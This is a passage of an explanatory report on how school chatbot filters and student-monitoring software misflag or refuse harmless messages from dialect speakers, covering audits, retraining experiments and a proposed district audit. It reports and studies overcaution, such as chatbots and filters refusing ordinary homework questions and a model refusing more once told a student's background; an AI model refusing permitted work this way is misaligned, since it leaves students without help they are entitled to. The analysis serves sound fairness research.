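These results are fairly reassuring about OpenAI's service. Even if every flag had been wrong, the false positive rate would have been below 0.1 percent. Many people in these countries grow up speaking Krio, Liberian English or another variety far from textbook English, and a filter that penalised all unfamiliar English would probably have produced more flags. Kim and colleagues also found that OpenAI's service wrongly flagged very few harmless prompts in any of the dialects they tested.

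Levonian and Henkel give no breakdown by dialect. If one group had sent a tenth of the messages and received all 43 flags, its flag rate would have been about 0.8 percent and everyone else's zero. The standard for a correct flag was also loose. A reviewer who thinks any swearing deserves correction would approve a flag on a friendly message that contains a swear word, and Levonian and Henkel don't say whether the reviewers knew each student's variety of English.

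The conversation also gave students little chance to use dialect. The chatbot opened it, ended each message with a question and stopped after about ten turns. In the classroom test, 65 percent of student messages in the top-rated conversations were a single word, with no grammar that a filter could misclassify. Students also weren't asking about murders in *Macbeth* or about contraception. OpenAI has since replaced the moderation model, so the error rates may no longer hold even for the same conversation.

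Levonian and Henkel hope that future versions will ask students about their cultural background so that corrections suit them better. That could help, but it could also lead to more refusals, a risk they don't discuss. In the experiments with invented users, telling Claude 3 Opus about a student's country and schooling made it refuse more often.

### EdChat and NSWEduChat

Two Australian states have built chatbots for their public schools, and both hold records that could show more than Rori's. South Australia developed its chatbot, EdChat, with Microsoft. According to the South Australia Department for Education's *EdChat* page, a message that triggers the filter may also produce a notification through the schools' existing internet filtering system. The notification goes to the principal or someone the principal chooses. Nobody monitors the chats in real time, and the school may not hear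 about a message sent at night until the next school day.

An outside review covered 9,766 students at 16 schools over the year to June 2024. The appendix to the review, the South Australia Department for Education's *EdChat* (2024), lists the charts in the main report, which divide students' use by gender and by how remote the school is. None of them covers blocked messages, flags, home language or Aboriginal status. The department describes the review as a study of uptake and usage, so the reviewers may not have intended to examine the filter.

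The reviewers sorted about 90,500 student interactions by subject, and 14 percent fell under either history or health and physical education. Those categories offer plenty of material for a dialect audit because they include wars, drugs, mental health and sexual health, subjects on which an innocent question can sound alarming. Before sorting, however, the reviewers had a language model condense each interaction into a short paragraph. If the model wrote its summaries in standard English, they would have lost the spelling and grammar that identify a dialect. A dialect audit would therefore have to start from the original messages.

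New South Wales tested its own chatbot, NSWEduChat, in 16 schools and then 50 during 2024. According to the NSW Government's *NSW to roll out purpose-built AI education tool*, the chatbot would be extended to all public school students from Year 5, with filtered content. The NSW Department of Education emphasises the time teachers saved in the trial and the high engagement in the schools. According to the department's *NSWEduChat Parental Privacy Notice*, the system records every question and reply, together with the child's name or another identifier. In principle, the department could match those records with what it knows about students' backgrounds, although privacy rules might limit this.

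A breakdown of NSWEduChat's flags by student group isn't easy to find. Neither the Rori paper nor the EdChat review's list of charts includes such a breakdown. American companies may hold larger collections of student chats, but MagicSchool's figures on false alarms, for example, aren't broken down by group.

The two largest American school districts will add little to the evidence this school year. New York City has effectively banned most student-facing AI up to eighth grade, and Los Angeles has suspended generative AI for all of its roughly 378,000 students (Hendrix, Mills Rodrigo and Karpas, 2026, *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle With Classroom AI Policy*).

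### Software that scans students' accounts

Most American schools also use software, such as Gaggle, GoGuardian or Lightspeed Alert, that looks for signs of danger or rule-breaking in students' documents, emails, chats and searches. In *Hand in Hand*, Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) report that 89 percent of teachers and 87 percent of students said their school did this monitoring, compared with only half of parents. The software usually alerts an adult rather than refusing a request, so its records are more like a chatbot's flags than a chatbot's refusals.

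The best public count of false alarms comes from Lawrence, Kansas. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes an Associated Press analysis of records from the school district there, which received more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework. Students in a photography class had to explain themselves to the principal after Gaggle flagged their pictures as nudity and deleted them. One student said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay, because it contained the words "mental health".

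Two-thirds is the share of Gaggle's alerts that were wrong. Its false positive rate is unknown, because the published figures don't include the number of harmless items it scanned. If it scanned a million, 800 wrong alerts would be a rate of 0.08 percent. Software can be right about nearly everything it scans and still produce mostly false alarms, because real emergencies are rare.

Adults endorsed a far smaller share of Gaggle's flags than of those from Rori's filter, but they were judging different things. Rori's reviewers asked whether a message deserved correction, while officials in Lawrence had to decide whether an alert pointed to a real problem. Insults deserve correction, but many don't point to a real problem. The officials also say that Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, which is a serious argument for tolerating some false alarms.

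The topics students write about can affect the number of alerts as much as anything about the students themselves. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in one year, about 10 percent of the district's enrolment. At the district's arts school it flagged about one in four, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. One student there had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Arts school students presumably write more fiction than others, which could explain much of the difference. An investigator comparing schools with different racial makeups could easily mistake a gap like this for dialect bias.

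Comparisons between districts are even less informative. Polk County, Florida, has more than 100,000 students, and its safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years. Lawrence received more than twice as many in ten months. The two districts may have used different settings, or the Polk count may include only the alerts that staff passed on to the programme.

Adults can also respond badly when the software had some reason to flag a message. Lurye describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee whose friends had teased her by calling her Mexican. She replied in a school chat with a joke about killing Mexicans, and Gaggle flagged it. Police arrested her that morning, and she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as intended and should have treated the joke as a teachable moment. A count of false alarms wouldn't capture what went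 wrong here, because the words were alarming and only the conversation around them showed that she was joking.

### How hard it is to get the records

The companies keep their false alarm rates private, according to Lurye, so the public learns them only when a school keeps its own count. The EFF, a digital rights group that campaigns against this software, says about 1,500 districts use Gaggle and that the company's secrecy makes independent checks difficult. Budington filed a public records request, *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*, asking the Lawrence district for any audit of the software's effectiveness or bias. Such an audit would be the natural place to find results broken down by student group.

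Students in Lawrence have had to go to court for much simpler documents. Nine current and former students sued the district over its monitoring in August 2025, and during the case the district quietly replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods. Student journalists asked for the contracts and emails about the change and waited months for them. Schneider (2026) reports in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that a federal judge found the district had not acted in good faith and later ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees. The trial on the monitoring itself is due in January 2027. Because of the switch, the Associated Press count describes software that Lawrence no longer uses.

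There is even less on record about GoGuardian. Neither it nor Gaggle replied when Teen Vogue asked for comment on a lawsuit over school surveillance brought by the Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University. Lightspeed replied that trained staff work alongside its AI to reduce false alerts. Staff review is sensible, but it makes the records harder to interpret. If staff discard wrong flags before the school sees them, the school's count will make the software look more accurate than it is. Staff who don't know a student's dialect may also pass on the mistakes they are meant to catch.

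### Race in place of dialect

None of these records includes students' dialects. Surveys of students come closest, because some compare answers by race. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Survey Research on Parent, Student, and Teacher Experiences* (2022) covered 348 high school students whose schools used monitoring software. Of these, 22 percent said a police officer or other adult had contacted them or another student over a possible crime because of something the software detected, and 33 percent reported a similar contact about mental health. Neither figure differed significantly by race.

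The digital rights group behind the same survey nevertheless concludes that Black and Hispanic students are at greater risk. It reasons that these students rely more on school devices, as its earlier research had shown, so the software scans more of what they write. This inference is reasonable, because a student with twice as many scanned messages can expect twice as many wrong flags, even if the software treats every message alike. But this difference comes from exposure, so a filter that handled dialect perfectly would not remove it.

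The lack of a racial gap in the answers isn't strong evidence of equal treatment either. The question covered "you or another student at your school", so a Black student and a white student who had both heard about the same case would give the same answer, whoever the case involved. The sample was also small once divided by race. The survey did show a large difference for LGBTQ+ students, 31 percent of whom reported contact over a possible crime, compared with 19 percent of other students.

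Later surveys from the same organisation add little about race and monitoring. *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025) compares the harms of monitoring by sexual orientation, gender identity and disability. Among students with a formal plan for a disability, 33 percent got into trouble for how they reacted when an adult confronted them about a flag, compared with 27 percent of other students, so even a false alarm can lead to punishment.

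The same survey does compare racial groups on web filters, which block sites and apps. More Black and Hispanic students than white students said their school was likely to block material about students of colour or immigrants. About seven in ten students and teachers at schools with filters said the filter had blocked something a student needed for an assignment. These answers are about the subjects of web pages, so they don't show how a filter treats a student's own English. *Hand in Hand*, the newest of the surveys, doesn't divide its monitoring results by race.

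Even a good comparison by race would be a weak test for dialect bias, as it was in the audits of tweets. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless messages in AAE and 1 percent of all others, and that Black students write a fifth of their messages in AAE. Their overall rate would be 1.2 percent, only a fifth higher than the rate for students who never write in AAE, even though the filter wrongly flags AAE twice as often.

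Multilingual learners would be easier to study because schools generally record who is still learning the school's language. Schools could compare flags for those students directly, although the comparison would mix learners' errors with messages in other languages.

### What never reaches the log

A filter's log includes only what the filter caught, so it may not show when the chatbot model itself declines to answer or asks a student to rephrase a clear question. In Rori's classroom test, one of GPT-3.5's replies began "Oh, it seems like you might not understand the question." It scored higher for harm than any of the model's other messages, but its score was only 0.01, too low for a filter to flag. The reply may have been appropriate, but a student whose dialect confused the model could get the same one, and someone would have to read the whole exchange to tell the difference.

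Students who give up because a chatbot misunderstands them are also hard to count. Students finished about 60 percent of their conversations with the chatbot Rori in the classroom but only 39 percent in public use. Boredom, the absence of a teacher, or repeated misunderstandings by the chatbot could explain the drop, and the completion rates don't show which.

Harmful messages that the filter misses are also hard to find, because they trigger no alert. Levonian and Henkel checked 100 random conversations from the classroom test and found no missed messages, but harmful messages were so rare that a sample of 100 could easily contain none. The check therefore can't show whether the filter would recognise a plea for help in Krio.

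Logs also omit messages that students decide not to send, and the original wording of those they rephrase. In the 2022 survey, nearly half of the students at schools with monitoring said they don't share their true thoughts online because they know someone may be watching. The Aboriginal English speakers interviewed in Western Australia switched to a "professional white voice" to make their devices work. If students do the same with a tutor, its log will contain little dialect and therefore few wrongly flagged dialect messages, which a school could easily mistake for proof that the filter is fair.

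## What a refused or misread student loses

When a filter wrongly blocks a question, the student doesn't get an answer. The student may also lose time rephrasing it and trust the chatbot less. If the filter alerts a teacher, the teacher may think less of the student. Researchers have evidence on some of these losses, but much of it comes from adults, voice assistants or tests that involved no students. No published study appears to have measured how much less students learn because a chatbot refused or misread them, whatever dialect they write in.

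### The same errors, shared out differently

Suppose each student sends 30 harmless messages in a term, and a filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of those in standard English and 2 percent of those in a nonstandard dialect. If one wrong block doesn't change the chance of another, about 26 percent of students who write in standard English will have at least one message wrongly blocked (1 − 0.99³⁰), compared with about 45 percent of those who write in the dialect (1 − 0.98³⁰).

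Errors probably aren't independent, though, because a filter reacts to wording and people reuse their own spellings and phrases. If 100 dialect speakers send 3,000 messages and the filter wrongly blocks 2 percent, about 60 messages are blocked. Those blocks might be spread randomly across the group, or they might all fall on ten students who write in a particular way and have a fifth of their messages blocked.

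| Among 100 dialect speakers | Errors fall at random | Errors fall on ten students |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong blocks | 60 | 60 |
| Students with at least one | about 45 | 10 |
| Students with three or more | about 2 | about 10 |

A school that counted only the students with at least one wrong block would prefer the clustered filter, which is better for 90 of the 100 students. But that filter would wrongly block one in five messages from the other ten. Mathspace permanently bans a student on the third medium-risk message, so nearly all ten could lose the tutor if the software rated their blocked messages as medium risk.

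Errors can also cluster in time. A student with an essay due on *Macbeth* may ask ten questions about murder in one evening, so most of the student's wrongful refusals for the term could affect a single assignment.

### The answer

How much a student loses from a missing answer depends partly on how good the answer would have been. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the maths platform Eedi report a trial with 165 students at five UK secondary schools. Students supported by LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, solved 66.2 percent of new problems on later topics, while those with only human tutors solved 60.7 percent. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school.

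A working chatbot is therefore worth having, but these trials can't show how much one missing reply harms a student. They compared AI tutoring as a whole with human tutoring, and a student who loses one answer in fifty still gets the rest.

Students can also learn more when they don't get the answer. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a randomised study in which students with an ordinary chatbot did better in practice but worse on a later test without it. A version that guided students instead of solving their problems kept the gain in practice and removed the later loss. So a tutor that declines to solve an equation may be teaching well. A refusal caused by a false alarm is different, because it offers no hint in place of the answer and is unrelated to what the student needs to practise.

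Students who rely on a chatbot may also cope badly when it stops helping. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved fraction problems with ChatGPT, which was unavailable for some of them. If the effect named in the title also holds for schoolchildren, some would give up on a problem soon after a filter blocked their question. Even for tutors that withhold answers on purpose, *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) found no earlier study of whether the help adapts as a student stays stuck.

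Some students have fewer other places to ask for help. In *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (2026), university staff thought a course chatbot helped students who had missed teaching, worked outside contact hours or felt embarrassed about asking basic questions. These are staff impressions rather than measured gains. Embarrassed students would presumably lose the most if the chatbot wrongly refused them, because they were trying to avoid asking a teacher.

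### A worse answer

A misread student may get a wrong answer. The best evidence comes from *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* by Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied learners' English. They used a language model to convert 2,850 multiple-choice exam questions and 1,333 logic questions into AAE, then gave both versions to seven models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the seven, and the average drop across all of them.

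| Subject | GPT-4 Turbo, standard English | GPT-4 Turbo, AAE | Average drop, seven models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Science and maths | 82.1% | 74.5% | 7.3 points |
| Social science | 85.3% | 71.1% | 11.0 points |
| Humanities | 80.4% | 68.7% | 10.3 points |
| Logic | 63.8% | 62.0% | 3.8 points |

When the team asked 100 of the questions ten times each, every model's answers also varied more for the AAE versions. An AAE speaker who asked the same question twice would be more likely to get two different answers and not know which to believe.

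The models also gave simpler explanations for AAE questions, though this is less clearly harmful than the lost accuracy. On a readability scale from 0 to 100, where higher means easier, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations scored 40.5 for standard English and 48.5 for AAE. Zhou and colleagues worry that the AAE explanations are oversimplified. They may be, but the standard English explanations were at college level, so a 13-year-old might well be better off with the simpler ones.

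Some of that loss could come from converting the questions into AAE. When the team turned them back into standard English, they measured 93.7 percent equivalence in meaning, so the meaning of a few questions may have changed. AAE speakers rated the converted text about 8 out of 10 for realism, but a student is unlikely to retype an exam question in dialect and include every grammatical feature.

### Marks and feedback

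A test on real student writing found a milder result. *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems* (Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues, 2025) used 394 written answers from ASSISTments, an online maths platform that American schools use. Each answer contained one of four features common in AAE, such as habitual "be" or a double negative. The researchers copied each answer, changed only that feature to standard English, and had GPT-4o mark both versions from 0 to 4. The originals averaged 1.36 and the copies 1.39, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

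This result is encouraging, but the test had limits. Most of the copies still contained other dialect features or misspellings, so the test compared answers with more dialect to answers with slightly less. The reported margin of error is also about as wide as it would be if the answers had not been paired, so the test could easily miss a small penalty. Even so, a penalty larger than 0.13 points is unlikely. At least one copy reversed the student's meaning by changing "no one can't pay no more than 12$" to "any one can pay more than 12$". A person made that change by hand, so people as well as software can misread negative concord.

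When the team described the four features to GPT-4o and told it not to deduct marks for them, the originals gained 0.34 points and the copies 0.26. The new instructions also dropped the requirement of a "complete explanation or justification" for full marks, and this easier standard could account for much of the rise. The gains therefore don't prove that GPT-4o had been penalising dialect.

These results are compatible with those of Zhou's team. One grammatical feature in a short maths answer may not affect a model, while a whole question in dense dialect causes it to make more mistakes.

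A model can also treat students differently because of what the prompt says about them. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama, all now old, comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. The team then repeated the request with the same essays and one added sentence about the student, such as "The student has an English language learner designation", and compared the words in the comments.

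With that label, the models wrote more about spelling, verbs, tense and apostrophes, and less about evidence, claims and reasoning. The share of feedback made up of the 20 words most typical of these comments rose 78 percent, from 4.9 percent without the label to 8.7 percent with it. Heavy correction isn't always wrong, since some learners want it, but a student whose comments are all about apostrophes gets no help with the argument.

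The models used words such as "powerful" and "great" more often for students labelled Black than for students labelled white, and "unclear", "evidence" and "grammar" less often. The team calls this withheld criticism, and it is hard for a student to notice because it looks like praise. Students labelled Hispanic got more attention to their English and less to their reasoning.

Some percentage increase was guaranteed because the team picked the 20 words that set the two groups of comments apart, then measured how much more often those words appeared in the same comments. Word counts also can't show whether the feedback was worse for learning, and no student revised an essay in response. The experiment did not vary dialect. When the team used only names associated with a race or gender, the shifts were smaller and less consistent, which suggests that explicit labels in a student's records pose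 more of a risk than hints.

### The time spent rephrasing

Students can rephrase a refused request, and they often lose very little by doing so. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines 10,536 messages from the chat histories of 36 undergraduates. One student asked ChatGPT why they were qualified for a job in a student residence, and it replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question and got a usable outline. The team judged that the student had lost two turns and nothing else.

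That student could tell what had gone wrong, which is harder when the chatbot doesn't explain the problem. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) studied 15 people who asked chatbots about their health. Seven had to guess at new wordings because nothing showed them which part the chatbot had misunderstood, and five said the replies kept returning to the same point however they worded the question. Three newcomers had the chatbot turn their own words into medical terms and then used those terms. A student could similarly have the chatbot turn their words into standard English, if they realised that dialect was the problem.

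For many AAE speakers this work is familiar. In *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies' Performance Disparities*, Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 African American adults who speak AAE. Most talked about voice assistants. Interviewees described correcting the software's output, switching to standard English before they spoke, typing instead, or asking someone else to speak for them. One who has a Google Home leaves the talking to a daughter "because it never understands". Another, a researcher who records Black patients, has to correct the transcripts by hand, which slows the research.

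Cunningham and colleagues call the extra work of being misunderstood "invisible labour" because error rates don't measure it. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, divides this kind of work into the mental effort of changing how one talks, the effort of keeping one's temper, and the time spent repeating oneself.

It is unclear how much of this applies to typed chatbots, because the interviews took place in 2021, before ChatGPT, and accents matter less in text. Current models can understand imperfect English very well. In *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool* (2026), four participants with limited English, more than half of the small group, said a chatbot understood their short, ungrammatical messages, and several were surprised by how much it could infer. A student whose tutor understood them that well might never need to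 rephrase, unless a separate filter blocked the message first.

Schools also have a reason to want students to practise standard English, since exams and many employers expect it. Some AAE speakers value help with it too. One of Cunningham's interviewees turns off automatic correction for text messages but loves it for work emails. But wrongly blocking a student's question is a poor way to teach standard English, because the block doesn't show which words caused the trouble or what the standard form would be, and it interrupts a question about something else. A teacher can ask for standard English in an essay without requiring it in every question to a tutor.

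Students may switch to another chatbot. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), an experiment with 132 programming students, 20 (15 percent) did so. Their most common complaints were that the assigned chatbot gave too little support or was too rigid. The share was highest, at 7 of 30, in one of the groups whose chatbot answered with guiding questions, though with so few students the difference could be due to chance. Students who switch can still get an answer, but a school that bought a filtered chatbot to protect students would have pushed some of them towards one it doesn't supervise.

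### Trust in the tool

People dislike refusals, but a few refusals don't necessarily put them off the whole system. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American adults 18 questions each. Some answers were true and some false, and most participants also saw some refusals. On a satisfaction scale from 1 to 5, unexplained refusals scored about 1.2, lower than even false answers, which participants recognised as less accurate than true ones. Yet people who had seen refusals rated the system overall about the same as people who had seen none.

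Explanations clearly helped only when refusals were rare. With two refusals in 18 questions, a short reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Four in 18 is about the rate that the ten unlucky students face in the clustered example above, so a polite explanation might do little for the students who are refused most often. The comparison is loose, because these adults hadn't asked the questions themselves, and the reasons they saw concerned missing or conflicting information, whereas a safety refusal can imply that the student's question was indecent.

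The undergraduates' chat histories give mixed evidence about what students do after ChatGPT refuses or misreads them. Students used ChatGPT less in weeks after it had more often said it couldn't do something, or after they had more often reworded their prompts. But a second analysis linked the same statements of inability to a longer span of use. That analysis used 23 predictors for only 36 students, which is far too many predictors for a reliable result. Most of the refusals concerned things ChatGPT could not do at the time, such as looking at a picture, so students had less reason to take them personally.

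Dialect speakers may take a failure more personally. In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), 30 African American users of voice technology kept a diary for two weeks. Twenty-eight had changed how they spoke to get better results, 23 felt frustrated by errors, and five blamed the errors on their own way of speaking. The researchers had chosen people who already believed that their speech caused errors, so the proportions don't apply to African Americans in general. Most participants blamed the technology, but the five resemble the Aboriginal English speakers who blamed themselves when a device failed.

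### Standing with a teacher

A wrong flag that reaches a teacher could do more lasting harm than a missing answer, but this possible harm has the least evidence. Nobody appears to have measured whether a mistaken alert changes what a teacher thinks of a student. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving teachers the same student's work, with and without a harmless message that a filter had marked as violent, and comparing their judgements.

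There are reasons to expect some effect. In reviewing earlier research, Tan and colleagues report that teachers' expectations can be lower for English learners, that white teachers tend to overpraise minority students and hold back criticism, and that biased expectations can affect learning. An alert would add to whatever the teacher already believed. If errors cluster, a few students would also trigger repeated alerts, and a busy teacher could take the repetition as confirmation even though each alert may be the same mistake about the same phrase.

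A teacher is the person best placed to spot the mistake. *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* (Tan, 2026) contrasts a teacher, who can judge case by case from knowing a student, with a model, which applies the same pattern to everyone with the same label. A teacher who reads the *Macbeth* question will probably dismiss the alert. But this protects the student only if the teacher has time to read the message and knows the dialect. Students have already had to explain themselves to a principal because of false alarms from monitoring software.

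### What a missed danger costs

These losses have to be weighed against the harm that filters prevent. Fei and colleagues tested a model on 801 harmful prompts written for educational and adolescent settings, and adding the EGS layer raised the share of clear refusals from 32.67 percent to 63.87 percent. Some of those prompts would affect a child's safety far more than a refused homework question would affect a grade, so a parent could reasonably accept some false alarms.

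This argument supports having a filter, but not one that raises more false alarms for dialect speakers than for Standard English speakers while giving both the same protection. Dialect speakers sometimes get less protection, too. OpenAI's moderation service, for instance, missed more harmful prompts in African American English and Jamaican English than in Standard English.

For a student in danger, a missed message is much worse than a false alarm. A student who gets no reply to a question about *Macbeth* can try again or ask a friend, but one who writes about suicide in words the filter doesn't recognise may not try again. A school that simply made its filter more lenient towards dialect would be accepting that risk for those students.

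## Fixes that have been tested and how a school can check

Kim and colleagues tested filters on matched prompts and also tried to repair one. They retrained the kind of model behind NSFW-T, the filter that had wrongly flagged many harmless prompts in AAE and Chicano English. They varied the amount of dialect in the training data and how much weight it was given.

### Retraining a filter

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model is confident and wrong. The team sorted its prompts into 12 groups, with one group of harmless prompts and one of harmful prompts for standard English and for each of five dialects. In the table, L₁ to L₁₂ are the groups' average losses, n₁ to n₁₂ are the numbers of training prompts in each group, and n is the total number of training prompts.

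| Method | What training minimises |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (n₁L₁ + n₂L₂ + … + n₁₂L₁₂) / n |
| Group-balanced batches | (L₁ + L₂ + … + L₁₂) / 12 |
| Worst-group training (GroupDRO) | the largest of L₁, L₂, …, L₁₂ |

Ordinary training counts every prompt equally, so the largest groups have the most influence. If 99.5 percent of the prompts are in standard English, the ten dialect groups together have 0.5 percent of the weight. Models train on small batches of prompts, which held 16 each in this trial. Group-balanced training gives each group an equal chance of filling each place in a batch. This raises the dialect groups' share of the weight to ten twelfths, or 83 percent, without adding any dialect prompts.

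GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) gradually shifts the focus of training to whichever group the model handles worst. Each group starts with a weight of 1/12. At every batch, the program multiplies each weight by e raised to the power 0.01 × L, where L is that group's loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A loss of 2 would raise a group's weight by about 2 percent before the rescaling. The team's version of GroupDRO also used balanced batches, so a separate test of balanced batches was needed to tell which of the two helped.

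All training sets were the same size, about 4,150 prompts. The team tested each model on the remaining tenth of the prompts in all six varieties, and kept all versions of a prompt together in either the training set or the test set. The figures below are averages over ten runs. The last column is the average difference, in percentage points, between a dialect's false positive rate and that of standard English.

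| Standard English in training | Method | Accuracy on worst group | False positive gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 100% | Ordinary | 68.17% | 11.47 |
| 99.5% | Ordinary | 84.58% | 5.24 |
| 99.5% | Balanced batches | 90.79% | 3.00 |
| 99.5% | GroupDRO | 91.50% | 2.93 |
| 99% | Ordinary | 99.54% | 0.12 |
| 99% | Balanced batches | 99.65% | 0.06 |
| 99% | GroupDRO | 99.92% | 0.02 |
| One sixth | Ordinary | 99.95% | 0.00 |

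The model trained only on standard English averaged 95 percent accuracy, which would have looked fine to anyone who didn't check the groups separately. Nearly all its extra errors on dialect were false alarms. The share of harm caught differed between dialect and standard English by less than a tenth of a percentage point under every method, so closing the gap did not mean missing more harm.

When the training set was 99.5 percent standard English, balanced batches reduced the gap by 2.24 points, and the worst-group objective reduced it by only another 0.07. Kim and colleagues therefore attribute most of the gain to balanced exposure. The objective may have added so little because the training set held only about 21 dialect prompts, or two per group. Ordinary training shows the model each of them three times, while balanced batches would show it each one about 500 times over a training run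 of the same length. A model can soon fit two prompts it sees that often, and once its loss on them is close to zero, there is little left for GroupDRO to reduce.

Even the gain from balanced batches is uncertain, because results varied so much from run to run that a difference of 2.24 points is less than one standard error, if the runs were independent. The trial gives much stronger evidence that the model needed to see some dialect. Going from no dialect to 1 percent, about 42 prompts across five dialects, cut the gap from 11.47 points to 0.12 without any special method. Kim and colleagues call a balanced set of safety data "practically infeasible" for marginalised dialects, but their results suggest that balance may be unnecessary.

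This test was unusually easy, so it doesn't show that 42 examples would fix a school's filter. The harmless prompts all began as photo captions, which GPT-5.4 expanded with phrases such as "35mm lens", and the harmful prompts came from a different collection. A model could learn to tell the two collections apart without learning much about harm, and accuracy close to 100 percent makes this a real possibility. GPT-5.4 also wrote the dialect in both the training and the test prompts, so the model only had to learn GPT-5.4's version of each dialect, while students' questions vary far more.

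Local training data doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms. At one setting, LionGuard, a filter built for Singlish, caught more harmful comments than OpenAI's service but wrongly flagged more than twice as many harmless ones.

### Changing what surrounds the filter

A district that buys a chatbot usually can't retrain its filter, but it may be able to change the threshold, or persuade the supplier to change what the filter reads and what happens after it flags a message. Kim and colleagues tested none of these remedies directly, and the evidence for them here is indirect.

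Group-specific thresholds are the easiest fix to set up. A filter that blocks standard English messages above 0.5 might block AAE messages only above 0.7. But software would have to identify the dialect first, and the detectors used in the tweet audits made many mistakes. Harmless and harmful AAE prompts can also have overlapping scores. In the examples that Kim and colleagues published, NSFW-T scored a harmless AAE prompt about a boy on a skateboard at 0.92, and an AAE prompt from the "bloody content" category about a relative turning into a monster at 0.84. No AAE threshold could allow the first and block the second. Raising the threshold for AAE would also remove some protection from the students it was meant to help.

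Translating each message into standard English before filtering looks more promising. Kim and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation service on their original prompts and on Gemini's translations of the dialect versions back into standard English. The service made the same decision on both for 99.9 percent of the harmless prompts and 97.8 percent of the harmful ones. Translation therefore caused almost no new false alarms, but it may not restore the protection lost in dialect. If the service missed the translated version in all of the 2.2 percent of harmful cases where its decisions differed, the loss would be about as large as the one dialect caused, which averaged 2.3 percentage points across the five dialects.

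Real messages would be harder to translate than prompts originally written in standard English. A translator that renders "kill" literally when the student means "hit" would turn a threat of a punch into a threat of murder. It might also refuse to translate the message. For 13 of the 23,080 prompts, all in the most extreme categories, every translation model the team could use refused. In a school, a refused message could be one that an adult urgently needs to see.

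Keeping the student's original words alongside the translation helps, but someone has to decide what to do when the two scores disagree. Blocking a message when either version scores high removes no false alarms, while blocking only when both do will miss harm that shows up in only one version. A sensible compromise would be to let the translation clear minor flags, such as those for rude language, but send any sign of self-harm in either version to a person. Translating every message also adds a delay and the cost of running another model.

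Moderation that reads the whole conversation addresses a different problem, words that are ambiguous out of context. If a student has just named the play and the act, "killing" in the next message is much easier to interpret. MagicSchool's system works this way, but the company doesn't break down its false-alarm figures by dialect. Reading the whole conversation doesn't help with a student's first message, and if the model misreads the dialect, earlier messages may give it more to misread. Processing longer inputs also takes more computation, and the filter reads more of what a student has written in private.

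The remaining option is to replace some blocks with an explanation and a way to object. The chatbot could tell the student that the message looked violent, ask whether it was about schoolwork, and carry on if the student said yes. In the experiment with American adults described earlier, a short reason made rare refusals more acceptable but didn't clearly help when refusals were frequent. The experiment didn't test appeals. Reviewing appeals takes staff time, though perhaps less than a school might expect. If 20,000 students each sent 50 messages and the filter flagged 8 in every 10,000, staff would have 800 flags to review. At five minutes each, that would take about 67 hours.

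An appeal corrects one mistake but leaves the filter as unequal as before. Students who assume they worded the question poorly may never appeal, so a school that counts only successful appeals could badly underestimate the problem. A student who writes about suicide needs help from a person, whether or not they appeal.

### An audit a district could run

Before applying any remedy, a district needs to know which errors its own chatbot makes. It can find out by testing the chatbot with matched pairs, as long as the dialect in them is real.

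Students who speak the dialect natively should write the harmless messages, with their families' consent and preferably for pay. The messages should be questions they might really ask, including some about *Macbeth*, wars, drugs and contraception, because filters are most likely to err on such topics. Someone fluent in both varieties should then write the standard English versions, keeping casual questions casual. Starting from the dialect avoids the stilted sentences that conversion rules produce, and matching the tone avoids the main weakness of the image-prompt tests. Another speaker should check that both versions of each message mean the same thing.

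The audit also needs harmful messages, such as threats and pleas for help. Adults who know the dialect, ideally school counsellors, should write these so that no student has to compose a message about suicide for a software test.

Testers then send both versions from test accounts with identical settings, each in a new conversation. They send both on the same day because a supplier can update a filter without notice. They should arrange in advance for alerts to go to the test team. Chatbot replies vary, so testers should send each message several times and count the most common outcome as the result.

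The district should keep separate counts of at least four outcomes:

- **Filter flags** on harmless messages, whether or not the student sees them.
- **Hard refusals** of harmless messages.
- **Soft refusals** of harmless messages.
- **Missed harm** among the harmful messages.

Adding these together would let errors offset each other. A filter that flags too many homework questions and too few pleas for help in AAE could flag the same total number of messages as it does in standard English.

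A tutor's hint can look like a soft refusal, so testers need a written rule for telling the two apart before they start. They could count a hint as help only if it responds to the student's question. Two people should score each reply without knowing which version produced it, unless the reply reveals it.

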